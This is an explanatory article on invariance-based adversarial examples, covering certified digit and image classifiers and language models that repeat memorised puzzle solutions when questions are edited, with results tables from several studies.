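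The paper marks its other results with a star because the pictures lie outside the range of changes the defence is meant to withstand. The adversarially trained network agreed with people on 56 per cent of the few-pixel changes and 16 per cent of the changes of 0.4. The sparse network agreed on 19 per cent of the changes of 0.3 and 27 per cent of those of 0.4. A network trained against changes of limited straight-line distance agreed on 27 per cent of the few-pixel changes, 5 per cent of the changes of 0.3 and 19 per cent of those of 0.4. All of these scores are below the undefended network's.

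Every network in the table did worse at 0.3 than at 0.4. This is because the test uses only pictures on which people changed their answer, and a smaller change to such a picture is less likely to alter the network's answer.

The samples are small. The percentages for changes of 0.3 are consistent with a set of 21 pictures, so the undefended network's 33 per cent would be seven pictures. The results also depend on which undefended network is used. The undefended network in the earlier version of the study matched people's labels on 54 per cent of the few-pixel changes, slightly less than ABS, and on none of the changes of 0.3.

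Tramèr and colleagues made a better comparison by varying only the amount of robust training. They trained one architecture against changes of up to ε per pixel, with ε ranging from 0 to 0.4. Networks trained with a larger ε agreed with people less often on the invariant examples.

### Why no single distance works

Tramèr and colleagues trace the conflict to the measure of distance. Suppose x2 is the closest picture to x that shows a different digit, so its distance from x is ε\*(x), and another picture, x1, shows the same digit as x but is further away. The distance measure then conflicts with the oracle, because it ranks a picture of the wrong class as more similar to x than one of the right class.

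If the radius is below ε\*(x), both pictures lie outside the ball. The network may then be too sensitive and mislabel x1. If the radius is large enough for the ball to include x1, the ball also includes x2, so a network that gives the same label throughout the ball must mislabel x2.

The paper illustrates this with a photograph of a hermit crab. Replacing the crab with a strawberry changes the picture by a straight-line distance of 22. Random noise of the same size is barely visible, but a ball around the photograph that contains every picture with such noise added also contains the picture with the strawberry.

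The argument concerns what robustness within a ball can guarantee. It doesn't prove that every network has one of the two faults, because a perfect classifier would label x1 and x2 correctly. That classifier would fail a robustness specification whose radius reaches x2.

A distance that always agreed with the oracle would remove the conflict, but building one is exactly as hard as the classification task. As the first section explained, anyone who had such a distance could classify every input correctly. Conversely, anyone with a perfect classifier could define the distance between two inputs as 0 if they get the same label and 1 if they don't. Every input is then closer to its own class than to any other, so this distance agrees with the oracle.

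### Uniform grey at 0.5

Carlini and colleagues note that no classifier can do better than guessing when each pixel can change by up to 0.5, since any picture can then be turned solid grey.

Every pixel value v between 0 and 1 satisfies |v − 0.5| ≤ 0.5, so the uniform grey picture g lies within 0.5 of every picture. If a proof with radius 0.5 covers a picture of a 3, the network must label g as a 3, and if another covers a picture of a 7, it must label g as a 7. The network gives g only one label, so all the pictures it can be certified on belong to one class. Its certified accuracy at this radius therefore can't exceed the largest class's share of the pictures.

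The most common digit in the MNIST test set is 1, with 1,135 of the 10,000 pictures, according to *Image classification using local tensor singular value decompositions* (2017). No network can therefore have a certified accuracy above 11.35 per cent at this radius, which a program that always answers "1" achieves.

The cap doesn't apply just below 0.5. If pictures contain only black and white pixels, a classifier can begin by rounding each pixel to 0 or 1. A change of 0.49 can raise a black pixel to 0.49 and lower a white one to 0.51, but rounding restores the original picture. The classifier's accuracy at 0.49 is therefore the same as on unmodified pictures, although people couldn't read a digit that differs from its background by 0.02.

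MNIST pictures are almost black and white, so rounding each pixel to black or white hardly affects accuracy. The earlier version of the study used a classifier that rounds in this way to make invariant examples. People see a 1 in one picture and a 4 in another, but the two are identical after rounding. A network can reach high certified accuracy at 0.4 because of this peculiarity of MNIST, without classifying digits as people do.

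### Overly robust features

The robust networks still do well on ordinary test pictures, even though they ignore changes that matter to people. Tramèr and colleagues explain this with overly robust features. These are properties of the input that predict the label within a dataset and survive large changes, but don't determine the correct answer. One example is the number of pixels brighter than 0.5. In MNIST, this number predicts the 8s fairly well, and changes of 0.4 per pixel hardly affect it. But it doesn't determine whether a digit is an 8, because an 8 can be thin or thick.

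A simplified version of their mathematical example has two inputs. The first, x1, is 0.5 or −0.5, and its sign is the correct answer. The second, x2, is 1 or −1. Its sign matches that of x1 only slightly more than half the time in the real world, but 99 per cent of the time in a tidy dataset.

Now suppose training requires the label to stay constant when each input changes by up to 0.99. Such a change can reverse the sign of x1 but not x2. A classifier that uses only x2 meets the requirement and gets 99 per cent of the test set right, even under attack. But changing (0.5, 1) to (−0.4, 1) reverses the correct answer without changing the classifier's output.

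The test set doesn't reveal this fault because its digits come from the same source as the training digits, and all of them are centred and straightened. Tramèr and colleagues suspect that even an infinite collection of such digits might not include their invariant examples.

Their explanation mirrors an older one for sensitivity examples, that networks rely on predictive features which tiny changes can destroy. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, found that the older explanation is incomplete, because some sensitivity examples exploit weaknesses specific to one trained network and don't fool others trained in the same way. Invariant examples might also have more than one cause.

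A researcher who knows that x2 is irrelevant can use data augmentation, randomising x2 during training so that it no longer predicts the label. For the digits, Tramèr and colleagues rotated and shifted each training picture slightly before adding the worst change within the limit. The resulting networks agreed with people more often on invariant examples with changes of 0.4. The augmentation also made it harder to train networks that resist large changes, as one would expect if that resistance partly depended on overly robust features. But networks trained against large changes still agreed with people less often than the undefended network did.

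### Training on both kinds of example

Another remedy is to add invariant examples to the training data. Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (*On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, 2023) generated 500 of them with the program by Tramèr and colleagues and had ten people label them. The team tested the networks on 100 handmade examples from the earlier study and on sensitivity examples with changes of up to 0.3.

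| Training | Unmodified digits (%) | Sensitivity examples (%) | Invariant examples (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 99.9 | 0.0 | 80.0 |
| Sensitivity examples | 96.2 | 88.9 | 57.9 |
| Sensitivity, then invariant examples | 99.0 | 52.1 | 67.0 |
| Both kinds together | 96.0 | 79.0 | 71.0 |

Training on one kind of example and then the other made the network forget much of what it had learned about the first. Training on both together gave a better compromise. Against a mix of the two, the network trained this way would have the highest overall accuracy if invariant examples made up 43 to 90 per cent of the attacks.

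The human labels were essential because the program assumes that its changes succeed, and people often disagree. When Rauter and colleagues used the program's own labels on the standard network, the network's accuracy on unmodified digits fell to 7.9 per cent.

Training on both kinds of example recovered some of the accuracy on invariant examples that robust training had lost, but none of these networks matched the standard network's 80 per cent. The experiment used only 500 invariant examples and one small architecture, so more data might still help. The scores also fluctuated during training. At one point they reached 87 and 76 per cent, but stopping there would mean choosing the network by its test results.

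### Would smaller limits avoid the conflict?

The most natural reply is that the limit of 0.4 was too large. If the limit is small enough, no change within it alters the digit, so the specification is correct.

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, support this reply with measurements. They measured the distance between the two closest training pictures from different classes, defining distance as the largest difference in any pixel. In MNIST it was 0.737, over seven times the limit of 0.1 that they treat as typical. In CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, it was 0.212, nearly seven times the usual limit of 0.031.

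They also prove that if the classes are at least 2r apart, some classifier is both accurate and robust up to r. It gives each input the label of the nearest member of any class. A picture changed by less than r stays within r of its own class and more than r from all others, so its label doesn't change.

However, this theorem also applies to limits that are too large. Half of 0.737 is about 0.37, so a classifier can be perfectly robust on the MNIST training pictures at 0.3. But people read a different digit in 26 per cent of the handmade pictures with changes of 0.3, and such a classifier would get all of those wrong. Yang and colleagues measured the gaps between pictures in the collection, but the invariant examples lie inside these gaps. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) describes the related problem that a picture can be far from all other classes but also far from the rest of its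 own.

The reply is much stronger at a limit of 0.1, because a new stroke could have a brightness of at most 0.1, next to old strokes of about 0.9. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) accepts a limit of about 0.1 as enough to prevent a change of class in nearly black-and-white pictures such as those in MNIST.

Tramèr and colleagues found that networks trained with a limit of 0.1 did worse than the undefended network on invariant examples with larger changes. These examples lie outside the limit, so they don't contradict any proof, but they show that robust training has side effects even for changes too large for it to protect against well. A network trained with a limit of 0.2 got only 6 per cent of sensitivity examples right at 0.3, yet it was more vulnerable than the undefended network to invariant examples of that size.

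For photographs, even the usual limit on changes is sometimes too large to keep the original label correct. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, attacked a very robust CIFAR-10 network with changes of up to 8/255 (0.031). Under attack, it got 73.71 per cent of the 10,000 test pictures right. Three members of the team and GPT-4 then labelled the 2,629 attacked pictures that had fooled it, and judged that 727 no longer fitted their original label.

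For 39 per cent of the 727 pictures, most of the people made the same "mistake" as the network. In these pictures, about 280 or 3 per cent of the test set, a change of 0.031 seems to have produced a different object. A network certified for those pictures would have invariant examples. The estimate is rough, because only three people took part and they also misread some of the original photographs. Still, 3 per cent is far below the 88 per cent for handmade digits at 0.4, so a small limit avoids most of the conflict.

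A separate limit for each picture might avoid more of it. The earlier version of the MNIST study found that some pairs of digits are easier to turn into each other than others, and warned that one radius may not suit all pictures. Ideally, the limit would be just below ε\*(x), but nobody knows how to calculate that. Having people try to alter a digit can show that a limit is too large, but not that it is small enough. If someone succeeds with changes of 0.3, ε\*(x) is at most 0.3, but if they fail, someone more skilful might still succeed.

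The distance between classes isn't a reliable guide to the best limit for training either. *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness* (2022) derived a limit from this distance for each dataset. Overall accuracy was highest when training used less than a fifth of that limit on CIFAR-10 and about twice the limit on a simple two-dimensional dataset.

Bartoldson and colleagues propose removing from the test any picture that no longer fits its label. Doing this raised their network's score from 73.71 to 79.49 per cent. They also call for attacks that produce only valid pictures. Validity would be harder to use in a proof than a norm ball, because the verifier would need a formula or a second network to decide which pictures are valid.

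## Language models that repeat a familiar answer to a changed question

A language model takes a text, such as a question, and writes a text in reply. For such a model, an invariant example occurs when someone edits a question so that its correct answer changes, but the model still gives the old answer. The original question is the reference input. Texts have no pixel values to measure, so a "small" change usually means a few added, deleted or replaced words.

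### A hundred lockers

A well-known puzzle begins with 100 closed lockers in a row. The first person opens them all, the second closes every second locker, and the third changes every third locker, opening it if closed and closing it if open. This pattern continues until 100 people have passed. How many lockers are open at the end?

Locker n changes state once for each divisor of n. Divisors come in pairs, such as 2 and 6 for 12, except that the square root of a square number pairs with itself. Only square numbers have an odd number of divisors, so only the 10 lockers numbered 1, 4, 9 and so on up to 100 end up open.

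In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) edited the puzzle so that it stops after the second person. This leaves every second locker closed, so the answer is 50. Google's Gemini answered 10, the solution to the original puzzle, to both versions. A model that had merely miscounted would more likely have said 49 or 51.

The same study prints a complete reply by OpenAI's o1 to an edited version of the "Linda problem", a classic psychology question. The original describes Linda as bright, outspoken and concerned about social justice, and asks whether it is more probable that she is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. The first option is right, because two things can't be more probable together than one of them alone. The edited version adds to the description that Linda is active in the feminist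 movement, and shortens the second option to just that. The second option is now certain, so it is the right answer. o1 instead recited the two original options, correctly applied the rule about joint probabilities to them, and concluded that Linda is more probably a bank teller.

### Synonyms and antonyms

A model can also fail in the opposite way, by changing its answer after a rewording that leaves the correct answer the same. Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, call inputs that cause this "fickle" examples and call invariant examples "obstinate." Welbl and colleagues had already studied the failure on invariant examples in 2020, as "undersensitivity" in reading comprehension, where a program answers questions about a passage.

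Chen and colleagues show both faults in a network that detects duplicate questions. It correctly classified a question about the difference between analog and digital systems as a duplicate of one about the main difference between them. Changing "digital" to "digitized" made the network stop classifying the questions as duplicates. It still classified them as duplicates when "difference" was changed to "sameness", and its confidence rose from 92.2 to 97.6 per cent.

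They then tested whether fixing the first fault worsens the second, as it does for images of digits. The networks, BERT and RoBERTa, had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. During robust training, the researchers repeatedly replaced words with synonyms at random. One attack then tried to change the network's answer by replacing words with synonyms. Another replaced a single word with its antonym and succeeded if the answer stayed the same.

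| Network | Training | Successful synonym attacks (%) | Successful antonym attacks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | normal | 36.6 | 57.5 |
| BERT | robust to synonyms | 10.6 | 63.3 |
| BERT | balanced | 25.7 | 34.3 |
| RoBERTa | normal | 30.9 | 55.9 |
| RoBERTa | robust to synonyms | 10.0 | 67.2 |
| RoBERTa | balanced | 27.5 | 33.0 |

Chen and colleagues propose balanced training as a remedy. It pulls the network's internal representation of a sentence towards that of its synonym version and pushes it away from that of its antonym version. Accuracy on unmodified sentences stayed within one percentage point of that from normal training. The training used the same kind of antonym edits as the test, so it may help less against other edits.

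The antonym figures are also based on the assumption that replacing a word with its antonym changes the correct answer, which isn't always true. If "great" becomes "bad" in "the weather is great, we should go out and have fun", it still follows that we should do something outdoors.

Much larger models still have the opposite fault of changing their answer when the correct answer stays the same. In *GSM-SEM*, Singh, Tu and colleagues (2026) rewrote school arithmetic problems with a new story but the same numbers and answer, for example by turning an infection into a rumour. Accuracy fell by 2.6 to 6.8 percentage points in all 14 model settings they tested, which included GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. Plain paraphrases lowered accuracy by at most 2.5 points. The measured drop for new stories is probably too large, because the researchers tried to remove easy problems by discarding many rewrites on which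 three other models agreed.

A wrong answer to an edited question can therefore have several causes. It counts as an invariant example only if it is the answer to the original question.

### Three collections of altered puzzles

Malek and colleagues collected 97 well-known puzzles and made each one trivial with a minimal edit. They tested ten models, and human annotators graded the answers. For eight of the models, the annotators also counted wrong answers that reproduced the original solution almost exactly. The error counts below are calculated from the percentages.

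| Model | Original puzzles correct (%) | Edited puzzles correct (%) | Errors on edited puzzles | Errors that repeat the original solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 79.4 | 17.5 | 80 | 40 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 78.4 | 38.1 | 60 | 36 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.8 | 62.9 | 36 | 20 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68.0 | 34.0 | 64 | 25 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 63.9 | 27.8 | 70 | 26 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.3 | 48.5 | 50 | 14 |
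| GPT-4o | 75.3 | 19.6 | 78 | 31 |
| o1 | 86.7 | 59.8 | 39 | 22 |
| o3 | 87.6 | 74.2 | 25 | – |
| DeepSeek R1 | 87.6 | 59.8 | 39 | – |

Across the eight models, 214 of 477 errors (45 per cent) repeat the original solution. Another 178 follow it less closely but contain some material from the original puzzle, such as a condition that the edit had removed, and some of these may also end with the old answer. o3 and R1 often gave only a final answer, so the annotators couldn't judge their reasoning, but the two models' wrong answers were usually the answers to the original puzzles.

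These percentages don't measure how often models fail on edited puzzles in general. The instructions for making the collection were to choose puzzles that models already solve, edit them in ways that large models get wrong, and try another edit if the models answered correctly. Choosing both the puzzles and the edits this way widens the gap between the two columns.

Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025), in *PHANTOM RECALL*, made 149 edits to 25 classic puzzles and tested 11 models. They reworded a puzzle if a model found an unintended but logically valid answer. Three people marked the replies of the six commercial models. On the edited puzzles, o3 got 60 per cent right, Gemini 2.5 Pro 58, Claude Sonnet 4 54, Gemini 2.5 Flash 48, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 46 and GPT-4o 30. Five small open models scored between 22 and 50 per cent. All models did much better on the original puzzles.

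Mukhopadhyay and colleagues attribute most of the errors to recalled solutions and needlessly elaborate reasoning, but they don't count how many replies repeat the original answer. In at least one of their examples, the model gave a different wrong answer. A man has to measure out four litres, and in the edited version one jug already holds exactly four. The correct number of pours is zero, but the model answered one. The classic version, with jugs of three and five litres, takes six steps, so the model's answer is wrong for both versions.

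The third collection, from *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2025), has 80 edited puzzles and 84 edited mathematics problems. To make the mathematics problems, a language model proposed five new conditions for each of 220 competition problems. A second model, o4-mini, removed edits that were contradictory or unsolvable, or that left the answer unchanged, and a person with mathematical training checked the rest. This left 84 of the 1,100 candidates.

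Jang and colleagues compared each paragraph of a model's reasoning with the solutions to the original and the edited problem, and calculated the share of paragraphs that were closer to the original solution. Accuracy hardly changed until this share reached about 40 per cent, and then fell sharply. A model can therefore begin with the familiar method and still reach the correct answer.

### Does longer reasoning help?

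The studies seem to disagree about reasoning models, which write out a long chain of steps before they answer. In the collection by Mukhopadhyay and colleagues, o3 was right on 48 edits that GPT-4o got wrong, while the reverse happened three times. But o3 is a newer model, so its longer reasoning may not fully explain the difference.

Jang and colleagues made a closer comparison using several models whose long reasoning can be switched on and off. The table shows the models' accuracy on the 80 edited puzzles.

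| Model | Without long reasoning (%) | With long reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 67.7 | 37.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 64.5 | 38.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.3 | 52.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.9 | 65.6 |

Reasoning considerably lowered three models' scores and barely changed the fourth's. But the 80 puzzles are variations on only ten ideas, so a few persistently difficult puzzles can affect the averages a lot.

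Cutting the reasoning short had a similar effect on mathematics. When Jang and colleagues made Qwen3-32B answer after 2,000 tokens (words or word fragments), its accuracy on edited problems from AIME, an American school competition, rose from 30 to 51 per cent, but its accuracy on the original problems fell from 73 to 29 per cent. A limit on reasoning isn't a practical remedy, because the model needs long reasoning for problems that really are hard.

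### Results from 2026

*The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 30 riddles and 30 edited versions without a trick. In one riddle, two fathers and two sons catch three fish and each get one, which is possible because they are a grandfather, a father and a son. In the edited version they catch four fish, so they can be four people.

Nine models answered each question ten times, without extended reasoning. They got 84.9 per cent of the real riddles right, but only 50.7 per cent of the edited ones. A group of 100 adults did better on the edited riddles, getting 80.5 per cent right, compared with 50.5 per cent of the real ones. The researchers accepted unintended answers that were logically possible, so strict marking doesn't explain the models' low score on the edited riddles.

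The newest models differed widely in how much accuracy they lost on the edited riddles. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 97.7 per cent on the real riddles to 34.6 on the edited ones, GPT-5.4 from 86.0 to 43.3, and Gemini 3.1 Pro only from 96.0 to 86.0. In 90.8 per cent of the errors on edited riddles, the reply relied on a trick where none was needed. This figure includes replies with a new trick, so the share that repeat the original answer could be lower.

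*How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) found the same fault in probability puzzles. In the Monty Hall problem, a contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens a different door that has no prize behind it, and the contestant does better by switching to the remaining door. The study included a variant in which the contestant should not switch, and several models still recommended switching.

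Some leading models therefore still had this fault in the first half of 2026, though Gemini 3.1 Pro mostly avoided it on short riddles. The riddle experiment doesn't show how the same models would do with extended reasoning, and newer models may do better.

### Memorised text

The most obvious explanation is that the original puzzle and its solution appear many times in the model's training data, and the model reproduces the solution when a prompt uses similar words. A second is that the model detects the edit but treats it as a typo. The model may also be unable to solve the edited question.

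Malek and colleagues tested the last possibility by moving 64 of the edited puzzles into a new setting. One puzzle has 15 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. Whenever two of different colours meet, both take the third colour, so they can all become maroon if each purple chameleon meets a yellow one. In the new version, fans of three football clubs switch clubs by the same rule.

All nine models in this test did better in the new setting, by 5 to 19 percentage points. GPT-4o rose from 33 to 52 per cent, o1 from 50 to 59, and o3 from 75 to 80. Both settings required the same logic, so the models can't have failed on the familiar wording only because they were unable to do the logic.

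The way the puzzles were selected weakens this evidence. Makers kept edited puzzles that models failed, but versions with new settings were kept only if the model that wrote them could solve them. Some of the improvement would therefore appear even if familiarity had no effect. The comparison may also understate the effect of memory, because models may still recognise the original puzzle in its new setting. The dice study found that stronger models sometimes recognised a famous problem in disguise.

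To measure memory separately, Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the first 40 per cent of a riddle's words and asked it to continue the text exactly. A model that reproduced more of a riddle was more likely to solve it, but less likely to solve its edited version. A one-standard-deviation increase in recall multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 1.43 for the original and by 0.76 for the edited version. Difficulty alone does not easily explain this pattern, since a generally more capable model should do better on both.

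However, memory alone doesn't cause the fault. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each reproduced 43 per cent of the riddles almost word for word, yet Gemini answered more than twice as many edited riddles correctly. Both models could recall the old text, so the difference must come from how they used it.

Two other studies give reasons not to blame memory for every such error. *Load-Bearing Context* (2026) altered the examples in language puzzles from a British school competition and found answers that contradicted the altered examples. The models might have memorised the published solutions or applied patterns from widely spoken languages. *Many Solutions, One Answer* (2026) removed clues from published logic puzzles so that each had several valid solutions, including the original one. Three smaller models showed no preference for the original. The original answer was still correct, so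 this didn't test for invariant examples, and nobody knows whether the models had seen these puzzles in training.

### Edits that look like typing errors

Some replies show directly that the model registered the edit but overrode it. One puzzle by Jang and colleagues describes a pair of rabbits as "permanently infertile", so their number never grows. A reasoning model changed this to "temporarily infertile" and calculated the Fibonacci sequence, the answer to the classic rabbit puzzle. Another model was told that a problem was not the Tower of Hanoi, a famous puzzle about moving discs, and treated this as a misprint.

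In an example from *ReverseMath* (2026), a problem whose answer was 20 is rewritten so that the correct answer is −1. The model calculated 100 − 101 = −1, wrote that a number of feet can't be negative, and then reached 20 through a plainly false calculation. Models returned to the original answer less often on newer problem sets, which fits the idea that they had seen the older problems more often during training.

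Jang and colleagues told Qwen3-32B that the edited AIME problems contained no typos and that it must follow the instructions. Three versions of this hint raised its accuracy from 30 per cent to between 36 and 43 per cent, still far below its 73 per cent on the originals. If the model did worse on the edited problems only because it took the edits for typos, and it accepted the hint, the gap should have nearly closed. But a model that dismisses one sentence of a question as a mistake may dismiss the hint too, so the test can't show how much of the remaining gap has another cause.

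Sometimes it is reasonable to suspect that a changed question is a misworded version of the familiar one. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues edited a puzzle about three ants on the corners of a triangle. In the original, each ant picks a direction at random. The ants avoid a collision only if they all go the same way round, which happens in two of the eight combinations, so the chance of a collision is 3/4. In the edited version, the ants "randomly pick the clockwise direction", and the official answer is 0. Three models answered 3/4, one of them with the explanation that it had read the phrase as "randomly pick a direction".

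A person might well read it that way too, since a choice with one option is not random. If most people did, 3/4 would be correct whatever the official answer is, and the reply would not be an invariant example.

### Why a passed test is not a proof

A test can reveal a fault but can't rule one out, even if it uses random inputs (see the first section). The edited puzzles are based on famous puzzles that people chose by hand rather than at random, so the results are weak evidence of how models handle edits to contracts, medical notes or computer code.

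Replies can also vary from run to run. A model that gives the old answer 5 per cent of the time has a 60 per cent chance of answering correctly ten times in a row.

A proof would have to cover every edit in some region and would need the correct answer for each one. Researchers can partly do this for synonyms by listing the permitted replacements for each word and proving that the answer stays the same for every combination. However, Chen and colleagues note that the usual methods for training networks to pass such proofs don't scale well to models like BERT. These proofs rule out fickle examples. But if a listed synonym changes the meaning, as when "the whole race of human kind" becomes "the whole competition of human kind", the proof can guarantee an invariant example, as it did for the certified digit classifiers.

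A model can be tested on every question in a small family if a formula gives the answers. For example, the locker puzzle could stop after any number of people from 1 to 100. A short program can send a model all 100 questions and calculate the correct answers, which begin with 100, 50 and 49 and end with 10. If the model always gives the same reply to the same text, a perfect score proves that none of these 100 questions is an invariant example, but the model could still fail on the same puzzle with doors instead of lockers.
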